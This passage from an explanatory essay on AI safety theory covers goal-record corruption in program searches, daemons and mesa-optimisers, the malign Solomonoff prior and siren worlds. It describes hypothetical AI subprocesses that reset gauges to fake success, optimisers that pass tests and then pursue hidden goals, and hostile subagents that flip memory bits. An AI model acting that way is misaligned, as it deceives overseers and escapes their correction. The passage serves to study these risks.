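The critic offered the claim as a guess about simulated minds, and it applies only to some goal switches. A goal switch will probably take many steps if a daemon must first develop inside the search and find the goal record. The stray write that puts −10 in cell 0 of the warehouse planner takes only one step. The running time therefore protects an agent much better against programs that plan a takeover than against programs that cause one by accident.

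Some crashes are slow too, such as a short loop that runs until it fills the computer's memory. A 20-bit loop that needs a billion steps requires a search effort of about 2⁵⁰, more than the 40-bit crash in the table. Designers can also rule out this crash in advance. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* weights programs by length, as the Solomonoff prior does, but considers only programs that declare their storage in fixed-size arrays, so the agent knows how much memory a program will use before running it. A timer like AIXItl's stops endless loops.

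On some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault called rowhammer. A loop that does this is short but may need 100,000 reads or more, which adds about 17 bits to its complexity. It can change memory that the program has no permission to write to. One online commenter imagined a plan that triggers the fault when a scoring function evaluates it, so that the function returns 999,999,999. If that is possible, even candidate plans that are plain data could corrupt a planner through its memory.

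How easily a blind search could break a modern computer is an open question. People have debated online whether a working approximation of AIXI would damage its own machine. One participant saw no theoretical reason why it wouldn't, but noted that modern computers have some barriers against a program that acts at random. The same participant expected the damage to be easier to demonstrate in the computer's core than in its files. Another suggested making the experiment safe by giving the agent full control of a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer.

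### What happens after the crash

The argument assumes that a crash ends the search, but many computers restart on their own. If the planner restarts and runs the same list of programs from the beginning, it crashes at the same program each time until somebody intervenes. It gets no work done, but it also never reaches the longer programs.

Suppose instead that the planner records which program was running when it crashed and skips that program next time. It then gets past the crashes one by one, so crashing first no longer protects it from a goal switch. The amount of computation needed to reach a long program still protects it. In the invented example, the 140-bit program remains out of reach however many times the planner restarts.

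That protection disappears if the goal switch is short. Suppose it is 60 bits long and takes one step, while the crash is still 40 bits long. The crash has about a million times the weight, but the search still reaches the 60-bit program after 2⁶⁰ steps. That takes about one second on the computer in the table and 37 years on a processor that performs a billion steps a second. If the planner skips its crashes, the 20-bit gap gives almost no protection.

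A planner that keeps a list of programs that crashed it and skips them would still crash many times, because the same fatal instruction occurs in many programs. Adding a harmless instruction to a fatal program, for example, can produce another fatal program that is not on the list. If one candidate in a million crashed the planner and each restart took a minute, the planner would spend about two million years restarting before it got through 10¹⁸ candidates.

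The agent might save this time by predicting which programs will crash, but no method can do that correctly for every program. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* made the same point about detecting suffering in simulated people. A rough test would either miss some cases or reject so many programs that it made the agent useless, and it might take more computing than running the programs.

Altair suggested limiting the complexity or size of computations. A search that refuses every program longer than 100 bits never runs the 140-bit goal switch, however often it restarts, but it can still run the 60-bit one. Altair also expected that such a limit would usually keep a system below general intelligence, which would make the agent less useful.

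A restart can also undo damage. If the warehouse planner reloads its goal record from a clean copy on disk each time it starts, a −10 in cell 0 lasts only until the next crash. When crashes are much more common than changes to the goal record, a changed planner would usually lose its new goal soon. However, Yudkowsky argues that an agent protects whatever its current goals are, so a planner that competently pursues the new goal has a reason to overwrite the clean copy.

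### How many extra bits a goal switch needs

Everything so far depends on the gap between 40 and 140 bits, which is made up. In the warehouse there is no gap, because the write instruction is 26 bits long whether the cell belongs to the search loop or the goal record.

Far more such instructions would damage the search loop than would reverse one of the planner's goals. The loop fills 2,000 cells, and each could receive any of 255 wrong values, so 510,000 different writes would damage it. To reverse a goal, a write must change the sign of one of the three weights. An eight-bit cell can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127, so 128 writes make the weight for punctual parcels negative, 127 make the weight for driving positive and 127 do the same for collisions, for a total of 382.

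If every damaged search loop caused a crash, there would be about 1,300 crashes for each reversed weight, roughly the ratio that a gap of 10 bits would give. The true ratio is probably lower, because real programs survive many errors of this kind. The gap for a stray write depends on how much memory the search loop and the goal record occupy, because the write is as likely to hit one cell as any other, and the goal record has fewer cells than the search loop.

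The argument also overstates what a program must supply for the planner to pursue a new goal competently. A program that changes cell 0 needs no planning skill, because the planner's search loop and simulator provide it. The program also doesn't need to specify a complete new goal. Writing 0 to cell 2 removes the penalty for collisions, and the planner will then accept any number of crashed carts to get one more parcel out on time.

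A program might even remove part of a goal without writing to it. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system often kills a program to free some, and the one it kills may not be the one that caused the shortage. A commenter in an online discussion of chess programs had seen this on Linux and worked out how a game-playing search could learn to exploit it, since the search plays better with the memory freed by killing other programs. If the warehouse planner checked for collisions in a separate program, a candidate that used up the memory might cause the operating system to kill the checker instead of the planner.

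Isolation lengthens the programs needed for both kinds of breach, but it may leave the difference in length small. Suppose a program needs 120 bits to get past the barrier, then another 10 to crash the planner or another 15 to alter its goal record. The totals are 130 and 135 bits, both too long for a brute-force search to reach. If one of these programs does get through, perhaps because the search had help, the odds favour a crash by only 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1.

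At those odds, a given breach has a 1 in 33 chance of altering the goal record. The chance that 23 breaches all end in crashes is (32/33)²³, or 49 per cent, so an agent that restarts cleanly after each crash has about an even chance of having its goal record altered at least once in 23 breaches. This assumes that the breaches are independent, as they might be if each came from a search on a different problem.

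| Extra bits to alter the goal record | Crashes per alteration | Breaches for an even chance of one alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 710 |
| 20 | 1 million | 730,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |

The barrier may also be easier to get past than its designers expect. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on how weighting programs by length can go wrong, illustrates this with an imaginary, wordier variant of Python that has a command, *exec*, for running ordinary Python code. The shortest program for a complicated task calls *exec* and does the rest in ordinary Python. If the variant has safety features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs all bypass them. A search that prefers short programs therefore favours whatever shortcut the language offers.

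Suppose that a stray write would take 200 bits in a safe language, but that a 30-bit command opens a mode in which the same write takes 26 bits. The write then takes 56 bits in total. The shortcut removes the protection that comes from length, but it shortens crashing programs as much as goal-changing ones, so it doesn't alter the odds between them.

### A damaged goal record may not contain a new goal

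The table counts alterations of the goal record, many of which would not produce a goal switch. In the warehouse, 97 of the record's 100 cells are spare, so most writes to it have no effect. Raising the weight for parcels from 10 to 11 makes the planner slightly more likely to choose a long drive. Only a change in the weight's sign, or a large change in its size, would make the planner work toward something else.

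The warehouse planner is unusually easy to redirect, because every number that fits in cell 0 is a meaningful weight. Another planner's goal might be a program of several thousand instructions that examines camera images and decides whether a parcel left on time. A random change to that program might stop it from running, make no difference, or cause it to give every plan the same score. The planner would not competently pursue a different goal in any of these cases.

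If one alteration in a thousand yields a competent new goal, a 5-bit gap makes the odds of a crash rather than a goal switch about 32,000 to 1, and it takes about 23,000 breaches to reach an even chance of a goal switch. Nobody knows the real fraction for most agents. It depends on how the agent represents its goal, and some representations need only a very small change. In at least one real training run, a reversed sign was enough to make a language model learn the opposite of what its designers wanted.

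The crash-first argument is strong for an agent whose goal is a long, fragile piece of code, but weak for one that stores its goal as a few numbers. People can read and check a clear, compact goal record, but it is also easier to corrupt in a way that leaves the agent competent.

### Searches that do not go by length

The argument's opening premise applies to Levin search and other methods that weight programs by length, but many program searches work differently. Evolutionary searches keep the candidates that score well, change them at random and test the results. The warehouse planner also works differently, because it reuses pieces of past successful programs from its library.

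A search that reuses code can find long programs sooner. Suppose the library contains a 60-bit routine for copying lists, and a fault in the routine lets it write past the end of the workspace. If later programs can call the routine with 8 bits, every program that uses the fault becomes 52 bits shorter. The search can now reach programs that would have taken 2⁵² times as long to find from scratch.

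Selection also treats crashes and alterations differently. A crashed planner returns no score, so the program that crashed it gains no advantage in the search. Suppose a designer runs many copies of the planner, each testing one candidate program. A thousand candidates get past the isolation; 970 crash their copies and 30 alter the goal record. If the designer discards the crashed copies and breeds new programs from the rest, only the 30 remain of the thousand. If an altered record also happens to raise the score of a program's plan, that program's descendants may fill the next generation. Crashes are still far more common than alterations, but that no longer protects the agent.

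*Computation Hazards* allows for searches like this. Altair distinguishes computations that run most algorithms from computations that are particularly likely to run hazardous ones. In his view, hazards that are rare among all algorithms would seldom turn up in an unguided search, but agents, and systems that predict data or answer questions, might well run them. A system predicting a world full of goal-directed agents may need to simulate them, and he feared that one might try to escape the simulation. The number of short crashing programs is little help in estimating this risk, because the system looks for accurate models of agents and may skip the short programs entirely.

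### What a crash shows about the rest of the system

If the crash-first argument is right, operators can be relieved when a planner crashes during a search, since it has stopped and its goal is probably intact. Some computer security specialists would instead see the crash as a reason to worry.

Yudkowsky gave the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. He wrote that they treat every crash as a security problem. Because the system isn't supposed to crash, a crash proves that some of their beliefs about it are false, and their beliefs about its security may be false as well.

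In a longer passage that Fomin quotes, he compares how two people react to finding an input that crashes the system. An "ordinary paranoid" thinks a crash is less serious than theft and waits for evidence that an attacker could use the bug to steal data. Someone with a "security mindset" thinks that a section of code is not working as expected and that nobody knows what else it might do. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which a security professional tries to convince a doubtful philanthropist that making software secure is a difficult problem of its own.

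One programmer replied that the OpenBSD developers need this rule because they use the programming language C, and argued that in most other languages a crash only rarely points to a security problem. A few operations that C permits, such as writing past the end of an array or using memory that the program has already given back, can turn a small mistake into faults elsewhere in the program. If the mistake corrupts a pointer, which is a number that records a location in memory, the next write goes to the wrong place and may corrupt another pointer. Each fault gives an attacker opportunities to cause more, until the attacker controls the whole program.

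The programmer distinguished defences that try to prevent the original mistake, such as safer languages and code reviews, from those that try to stop one fault from leading to several more, such as sandboxes and random memory layouts. For AI, the programmer similarly asked how much initial control an optimiser inside a search needs to take over the search. Nobody has a good measure of this. In computer security, the price of a working attack roughly indicates how hard it is to get from a bug to full control. Judging by these prices, the programmer thought security had improved somewhat over the previous decade.

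Another participant granted that C is terribly unsafe but disagreed. If a safety-critical system written in any language does something its designers thought impossible, their understanding of it is wrong, including their understanding of why it is safe.

The dispute is older than this exchange. In *Thanks for proving Bernstein right*, part of a discussion of secure mail software, man_ls (2007) attributed the idea that every bug might be a security problem to OpenBSD people and wrote that it was "not shared by many". An opponent answered that seemingly harmless bugs had repeatedly turned out to be exploitable, and that identifying the harmless ones was more work than fixing them all.

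The two views answer different questions about the warehouse planner. Attackers turn crashes into takeovers through skill and deliberate effort, whereas a candidate program that corrupts one pointer by accident is more likely to just corrupt another and stop. So the high rate at which experts exploit bugs in C is poor evidence about how often a blind search would change a goal. But if the designers believed that no candidate could stop the planner, a crash proves them wrong, and other candidates may have got past the same barrier without causing a crash. If there are 32 crashes for every altered goal record, ten crashes in a year imply an expected 0.3 altered records that year, and a planner with an altered goal would still appear to be working.

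Fomin also passes on an objection from a friend who uses OpenBSD. The friend thought that Yudkowsky's description was inaccurate, because OpenBSD crashes on purpose when that is the safer choice. Its core, the kernel, has a procedure for crashing in a controlled way. For ordinary programs, the system is stricter still:

- Linux and macOS allow a formatting command that can write to memory, and their manuals warn about the danger. OpenBSD aborts any program that uses it.
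- A program can promise to use only certain functions of the system. If it breaks the promise, OpenBSD kills it.
- OpenBSD forbids memory that a program can both write to and execute. An administrator can choose to make every violation fatal.

OpenBSD also uses a new random kernel layout each time it boots. An attacker whose wrong guess crashes the machine therefore has to start over, whereas on a system that kept running, the attacker could use what the failed guess revealed.

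Moving the goal record after each failure helps less against a blind search than against an attacker who learns. Suppose the record could be in any of 1,000 places. A search that tries them in turn finds it after about 500 attempts on average if the record stays where it is, and after 1,000 if it moves after every failure. Moving the record therefore only halves the rate of success, although each failure also forces a restart.

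Deliberate crashes could be more useful to the planner. Suppose it keeps a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of cells 0 to 99, and halts whenever the checksum doesn't match the cells. A single write that puts −10 in cell 0 would then cause a crash. To change the goal without stopping the planner, a program would need a second write to correct the checksum, making the program 52 bits long instead of 26. The extra length lowers its weight by a factor of 67 million and creates the gap that the crash-first argument assumed.

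## Arguments that a subprocess can corrupt the agent through its answers

A checksum on cells 0 to 99 halts the warehouse planner when a stray write changes its goals. Neither a checksum nor better isolation protects against the forecasting program that overstates demand for one supplier's goods, because the planner installed that program itself. People have argued about this danger mostly through thought experiments and informal mathematics in forum posts and comments.

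### The rocket and the simulated civilisation

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. If the aliens have their own reasons to want a working rocket, they may send a design that would reach Neptune but may also include robots that pursue the aliens' values after landing. The simulation remains isolated throughout, since only the design the agent requested leaves it.

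Taylor wondered why an agent would design better rockets by thinking about somebody else thinking about rockets. She gives one answer with a toy model. A design is a string of bits, and it works if its hash, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without calculating it, begins with 100 zeros. The first bit is 1 if the design is treacherous and 0 if it is honest. The agent cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery, so suppose it gains 10 points for a working rocket and loses 1 for treachery. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one honest, and the agent knows neither.

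Finding a working design by trial and error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ attempts a second. Checking a design takes only one calculation, so when the aliens send the treacherous design, the agent confirms that it works and builds it, scoring 9 points instead of 0.

The agent can read the first bit as well as the aliens can, so they haven't deceived it. It accepts the treachery because it has no other rocket. The result also assumes that both sides use causal decision theory, which judges each action only by what the action causes. If the aliens wanted a working rocket for its own sake, an agent that could bind itself in advance to refuse treacherous designs might get the honest one.

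Taylor argued that an ideal agent should not end up in this position. If the agent could see the two designs that the aliens know, it would ignore their message and pick the honest one. The agent's own computer calculates everything the aliens know as it runs the simulation, so in principle the agent should be able to learn those facts directly.

Taylor acknowledged that a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, is not ideal in this sense. It runs a market where small programs called traders bet on the statements. When a trader works out a fact before the market does, the inductor can at first learn it only from the trader's bets. Taylor thought a better algorithm might learn from every fact computed anywhere inside it. This could fail if simulating minds with other values were the most efficient way to discover some facts and the agent could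 not read those minds' conclusions directly. She noted that such a case would count against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

In the comments, one reader defended treating a poorly understood algorithm as a hostile party. Suppose an exact solution takes 2ⁿ steps, and a shortcut with a small, unknown bias takes n². For a problem of size 50, that is about 10¹⁵ steps against 2,500. Other commenters expected that the agent could learn whatever knowledge the shortcut contains, but that this might take unreasonably long, just as the exact solution would. If so, the agent would have to choose between the shortcut's speed and the safety of understanding it.

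A single treacherous rocket does not change the agent's goals, because the agent still ranks outcomes as before. But if the agent then asked the same aliens for a better planning program and installed it, their values could affect all its later decisions.

### Daemons and the cost of defending against them

If the agent's search for good designs produced the aliens and they have aims of their own, they are daemons. *Optimization daemons*, an Arbital article, describes how strongly optimising a system can turn that system into an optimiser. Its main example, which Wei Dai also used in 2003, is natural selection producing human brains that no longer reliably serve reproduction. The article also describes a hypothetical AI that heavily optimises one of its internal systems until a daemon takes over. The daemon's goal might be something that used to correlate with the amount of free memory.

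The article gives four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever an AI optimises anything:

- The optimisation is too weak to produce a daemon, and the designers know this.
- The search space is too limited to contain a daemon however hard the AI searches it. Small neural networks with three layers and no loops probably meet this condition.
- The AI understands optimisation well enough to avoid creating other reasoners.
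- The AI creates only sub-agents that share all its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

The warehouse planner meets the second condition when it compares routes written as lists of moves, but not when it searches through programs that can compute anything. The third condition is hard to meet with simple rules, because a rule that excludes one type of daemon may let through a similar one.

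Taylor later decided that her argument about ideal agents does not hold in general. She came to expect that even a maximally efficient agent would contain daemons and spend part of its resources on an "immune system" against them. She pictured the agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and levels of subagents below it. At each level, something could corrupt the goal passed down from the level above.

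She also gave a reason to think effective defences need not make an agent less efficient. Daemons that take over an agent need defences against daemons of their own, or they will lose control in turn. Unless this goes on forever, it must end with some agent whose defences work. She compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it cannot then find food. Any animal that lives as whales do must also defend itself against cancer, so cancer gives the whale's rivals no advantage. The analogy suggests that an agent can defend itself and remain efficient, but not that any particular agent will.

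One of Taylor's examples connects bad answers to damaged memory. In it, an agent's goal concerns only an idealised computer, but the agent runs on real chips that are vulnerable to rowhammer. The agent will develop defences against every attack possible on the idealised computer but none against rowhammer. A hostile subagent could then use rowhammer to flip bits in the agent's memory. The counting arguments about stray writes wouldn't apply, because the subagent would choose which bits to flip.

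A commenter doubted that defences would continue to need few resources. Suppose each level of a hierarchy uses 10 per cent more resources to guard against the level below, with the world guarding against nations, nations against cities, cities against individuals, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If these increases multiply, everything takes 2.6 times the resources after ten levels and 6.7 times after twenty.

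Another participant thought a sophisticated agent might accept daemons because it could gain as much value by taking over other agents as it lost to its own daemons. Over time, the values of the most efficient daemons would displace everyone else's, including those of humans. This participant expected the overhead of defences to be too small to matter in practice today, but large enough to prevent a proof that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one. A sceptic replied that well-built minds may never develop sophisticated daemons. The visual system in the human brain, for example, does not seem to attempt a takeover.

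### Why a subprocess cannot carry the whole goal

Giving every subprocess the parent agent's full goal, so that no part has any other aim, would defeat the purpose of a subprocess, which is to make a problem smaller. *Embedded Agency* explains this in its section on "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Suppose the warehouse planner hands battery charging to a subprocess. If the subprocess had to consider every parcel, cart and roll of tape before choosing a charging time, it would be a second warehouse planner, and the first would have gained nothing.

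The planner therefore gives the subprocess a smaller goal, such as keeping the average battery above 60 per cent. The subprocess can achieve this by leaving every cart at its charger all day. The smaller goal has to point to the larger one, but nobody has a general method for making it do so without including the whole larger goal.

The planner also depends on reports. If it judges a subprocess by battery readings, the subprocess can earn the same rating by resetting the gauges as by charging the batteries. *Embedded Agency* asks how an agent can tell a subsystem to "do X" rather than just convince the wider system that it is doing X. This problem is familiar from human organisations, but here selection adds to it. If the planner tries thousands of subprocesses and keeps the best-rated one, it will favour one that resets gauges even if nobody designed that subprocess to cheat.

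*Embedded Agency* gives another example, in which one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses them to track its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the first than to succeed. A design should therefore not depend on its parts being about equally powerful.

According to *Embedded Agency*, designers who write every subsystem themselves can probably solve these problems. But once an agent has divided a task as far as it knows how, it must search by trial and error, and that search may find a program that is itself a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* named the outer search the "base optimiser" and the one it finds the "mesa-optimiser", and most later writers use these terms. If the base optimiser's goal is to get pizza, the mesa-optimiser's goal might be to knead dough. The mesa-optimiser's goal must be easier to pursue than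 the original, because repeating the whole original search would save no work. The two goals will therefore usually differ, even if the designers gave the base optimiser the right one.

Testing may not reveal the difference, because a mesa-optimiser that understands its situation has a reason to do well on every test and pursue its own goal afterwards. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the limits of testing with a simplified problem. An agent wants a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The agent cannot understand the code and can only watch the output. Some programs of length *L* will print 1 for a long time and then print 0. If BB(*L*) is the longest such delay, the agent has to see a program of this length print BB(*L*) ones to be certain that the program is safe.

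BB(*L*) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all the programs doesn't help much, because there are only about 2ᴸ of them. Even if every program but the worst were easy to check, the average wait would be at least BB(*L*)/2ᴸ, which also outgrows every computable function. Short programs are easier to trust, but the confidence gained from testing falls very quickly as programs get longer. Limiting how fast a program may reach its conclusions doesn't avoid the problem, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer. The warehouse's forecaster could pass a test on 500 past weeks and still contain an instruction to change its behaviour in week 501.

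A recent forum discussion describes subprocesses by how closely the parent agent manages them. For example, an agent that wants caffeine might start a subprocess to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent decides on tea, the coffee subprocess should stop, rather than keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop or damage other processes in order to get coffee. A managed subprocess works within a set domain, cannot consider certain options, and has to accept changes from its parent. An unmanaged one has none of these limits, and there are many degrees between the two.

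One writer argues that closely managing subprocesses weakens them, because blocking a small set of forbidden thoughts also blocks many useful ones. The writer's alternative is to select subprocesses that already value honesty and cooperation, then leave them free. This argument is based on the writer's observation of minds, not on an experiment. Selecting for trust is also difficult because a parent agent has to judge a subprocess's values from its behaviour. The writer also expects loosely managed AI systems to outcompete closely managed ones, so competition could push designers to remove the limits.

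### How a short program could contain an intruder

In the crash-first argument, a preference for short programs protects the agent, because changing a goal takes more bits than breaking a machine. The same preference helps the intruder in an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which Mark Xu sets out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*:

1. An agent uses the Solomonoff prior to predict some data, such as what a person will type next. Only a program's length affects its weight, not its running time.
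2. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds with simple laws.
3. In some of these worlds, intelligent beings evolve and spread.
4. The beings realise that their world is simple, so that it has weight in the predictions of agents in other worlds. They work out which places in their world such an agent would read as output.
5. They take control of those places and write accurate predictions there, which keeps their program in the running.
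6. When the agent faces an important decision, they write whatever prediction will lead it to do what they want.

Xu estimated how long such a program would be, using Conway's Game of Life as the simulated world:

| Part of the program | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 | 48 |
| Starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square | 8 | 64 |
| Which cell to read, and when | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 128 |

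The first row comes from the shortest of several programs hobbyists have written. The second is a guess that some pattern of this size would lead to intelligent life. Xu allowed for this uncertainty with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The total is less than the 140 bits of the invented goal switch in the crash-first argument, which had to specify where the goal record was and what to write there. This program doesn't mention the agent, because the beings work out how to influence the agent while the program runs. Crashes don't protect the agent either, because a program that stops early fails to reproduce the data and drops out of the prediction without harming the agent.

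The program's running time would still protect the agent. If intelligent beings took 10⁵⁰ steps to appear, Levin search would treat the program as if it were 166 bits longer. The total would then be 294 bits, far beyond what any real computer could search.

A short program also needs to predict as well as its honest rivals. An honest program that simulates our universe has to specify the location of the one person whose typing it should predict, which takes many bits. The beings can save bits by concentrating on the predictions that matter to them. Xu suggests, again as a guess, that they might care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. Ignoring everything else would gain them a factor of between a billion and a trillion, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over the honest program.

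One objection is that a program that gives honest predictions and later hostile ones must be longer than one whose predictions stay honest. Xu answers that the simulated beings decide to switch, so the switch isn't written into the program. Another objection is that beings from many worlds would want different things, so their influences would cancel out. But a program's weight halves with each added bit, so a world 10 bits simpler than its nearest rival has about a thousand times the influence.

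A reviewer of Xu's essay thought it placed too much blame on the Solomonoff prior. In the reviewer's view, the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses concern only its own observations. Such an agent has to explain why it sees the world from this particular point of view, and "Somebody is simulating this point of view" can then seem a better explanation than the truth. Another reader suggested that an agent should stop whenever two of its motives conflict. The reviewer replied that an agent that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything, while one that allowed some margin would still follow the hostile hypothesis because it would seem so much more probable.

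### Attempts to repair the prior

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considered whether a better method of prediction would remove the danger. In her example, people want to predict what someone will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. They use a predictor built on the assumption that it is a physical object somewhere in the universe, so it can estimate its location without help from simulated aliens.

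Aliens could respond by building many copies of this predictor and feeding each one the same data that the real one has seen, followed by a message designed to manipulate its users. Most predictors with that data would then belong to aliens, so the real predictor would predict the aliens' message. Aliens with many spare galaxies could do this without simulations by building real planets as "zoos" and using tiny robots to influence what the person in the room writes.

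The predictor could give more weight to copies whose decisions affect more of the universe, but somebody would first have to define which parts matter. Penalising slow programs seems more promising, because simulating a universe takes a long time. Taylor doubted that this would work, since a program could reason in general terms about the probability that Earth is a zoo without running a simulation, and such reasoning could be both short and fast. A commenter asked how the program could know what the aliens would write unless it simulated them. If it couldn't, a limit on running time would provide much of the protection that the Solomonoff prior lacks.

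Another commenter proposed giving the agent its own source code in a way that takes few bits. "The place where this code is running" would then be a short description, and the honest hypothesis would need fewer bits to locate the agent.

### Replies since 2024

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) disputes the fourth step. Beings inside a program can influence the Solomonoff prior, but no program can compute it, so they cannot calculate what an agent that uses it would do, and therefore cannot steer it. At best they can study agents that use a computable approximation. Any useful approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the beings would have almost no influence over the approximation.

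The beings also learn too late what the agent will read from their world. To find out, they have to simulate the agent, which is running a simulation of them, and each simulation runs slower than the world containing it. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the agent reads its prediction, that moment is already in their past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

In reply, one reader compared the beings to one of ten experts who advise a government. An expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and can exploit this without building a copy of the government. The post's author answered that some approximations go badly wrong however small the error. For example, a calculation that leaves out the very thin layer of air clinging to an aeroplane's wing gets the forces on the wing wrong. A system that contains itself might be equally sensitive to small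 errors. Another commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* largely agreed with the criticism, but said the problem was a confused hypothetical situation rather than a wrong argument. The commenter thought everything depends on how the agent gets access to a prior that nobody can compute.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024) argues instead that the Solomonoff prior contributes little to the argument and that a more general argument can replace it. If this is right, showing that nobody can compute the prior doesn't remove the danger.

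*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a move from rejecting the argument to accepting part of it. The post calls the world where an agent uses the prior Predictoria, and the world whose inhabitants want to influence it Adversaria. The change of mind came from recognizing that the Solomonoff prior has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. Nothing in the prior rules out that its data come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to explain why they come from a machine on an inhabited planet. Adversaria provides an explanation that takes few bits, because its inhabitants would only bother to simulate worlds with decision makers in them.

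The post quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which both worlds have the same laws of physics. A program for either world then needs the laws, a starting state and a pointer to the right planet. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, and each pointer is about as short as the pointer to the real planet, the simulations together have a trillion times the weight of the real Predictoria, an advantage of about 40 bits.

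But the argument requires Adversaria to have simple laws, contain a great deal of computing power, and develop intelligent life fairly early, and that life must care very much about influencing other worlds. Predictoria's agent must also be able to reason about Adversaria. The hypothesis loses weight every time an important moment passes and nobody intervenes. The author concluded that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

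A commenter defended a computable version of the prior, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Over all its predictions, this predictor's total error exceeds that of any program within those limits by at most that program's length in bits. If one of those programs is honest and 500 bits long, the predictor's total error is at most 500 bits greater than that program's.

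Critics replied that this guarantee does not restrict when the errors happen. If the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,024, it loses 10 bits. The limit would allow 50 such errors, and a program with its own goals could save them for the decisions that matter most. Strict time limits also rule out an exact simulation of our universe, so the predictor has to rely on efficient shortcuts, some of which could themselves be reasoners.

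### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a daemon

Christiano thought the danger in the Solomonoff prior comes from having too much computing power. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A circuit here is a fixed network of simple logical operations, and its size measures how much computation it does. He suspected that it could not.

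His reason was that a daemon does unnecessary computation. A daemon that predicts well in order to survive has to decide each time whether to do so. A smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and simply predict well, so it would be unable to decide otherwise.

Christiano saw two difficulties in turning this into a proof. The first is that nobody has an exact definition of a daemon. The second is that somebody could scramble a daemon's circuit so thoroughly that no efficient method could separate the useful calculation from the rest, which rules out a proof that starts with the daemon and trims it. One reader pointed out that a proof only needs to show that a smaller circuit exists, not provide an efficient way to find it.

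Other readers looked for daemons that could remain even in the smallest circuit. Suppose we want the smallest circuit that is as good as a human at leaving descendants. A circuit that had to work out from first principles why it should eat and make friends would be large. A smaller one would just want food and friends, and would keep wanting them in a new environment where they no longer led to descendants. Christiano's argument rules out an agent that solves the problem as a means to something else, but not one that values the useful steps for their own sake.

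In another example, an agent trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, so the smallest accurate circuit contains a model of the opponent. The opponent knows about the training and imitates a different player in the early games, one whose strategy invites a reply that the opponent can later exploit. The smallest circuit that fits those games then contains a model of the imitated player.

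A daemon might also influence an answer while making the program almost no larger and the answer almost no worse. For example, a program that looks for the shortest route through a set of cities may find several equally short routes. If it first checks the routes that start with a particular city, it will sometimes return one of those, and it doesn't need to be any larger to do so.

Xu's essay includes a more general argument from Evan Hubinger. The fastest way to solve a classification problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Requiring the search to find the fastest possible network would make the search take longer and slow the whole program. The fastest program overall can therefore contain a network that wastes time, and a daemon could use that time. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's question found a similar argument reasonably convincing, namely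 that the smallest circuit may do some learning internally and so produce a deceptive optimiser. The participant also asked whether the search for small circuits causes this problem or only passes it on from the learning inside the circuit. If only the learning is at fault, penalising computation could still be part of a safe method.

A sceptic thought the approach was premature and compared daemons to code injection, an attack in which a program runs its input as instructions. Code injection has no deep theory. Programmers know many ways it can happen and a defence for each, but no company could credibly claim that its software was immune to all of them. The sceptic recommended collecting concrete cases of daemons in particular AI designs before trying to prove that a design has none. Christiano's side of the discussion replied that the Solomonoff prior was one clear case and that any learning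 algorithm might be vulnerable, so it made sense to look for one that was not.

The sceptic doubted that even the Solomonoff case would be hard to handle. An agent that simulates hostile beings in enough detail to receive their messages can also watch them plan the attack. People imagine what their enemies are thinking without losing control of their own minds. This is a fair point about an agent that inspects its simulations, but the warehouse planner looks only at its programs' output.

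### Bad answers without an intruder

A search can return a harmful answer even if nothing inside it has a goal. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong first imagines an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, whose approval makes a world real. The AI designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering where they will not look. It can do this because a whole future is far more complicated than any inspection.

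Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren world is still one of the possible worlds, so an exhaustive search will find it. A more common danger is what he calls a marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but scores extremely well because everything in it serves to impress the inspectors. A world of puppets that do nothing but convince outsiders they are happy would score higher than a truly happy world, where people don't spend their time that way.

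The harm depends on how hard the search optimises. Suppose that among a trillion possible plans, a million are good and a thousand are bad but fool the inspector into giving them the highest scores:

- A search that examines every plan and takes the highest score always picks a bad one.
- A search that picks at random from all the plans that seem acceptable gets a bad one about once in a thousand times.
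- A search that examines only a thousand random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a bad plan, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a good one.

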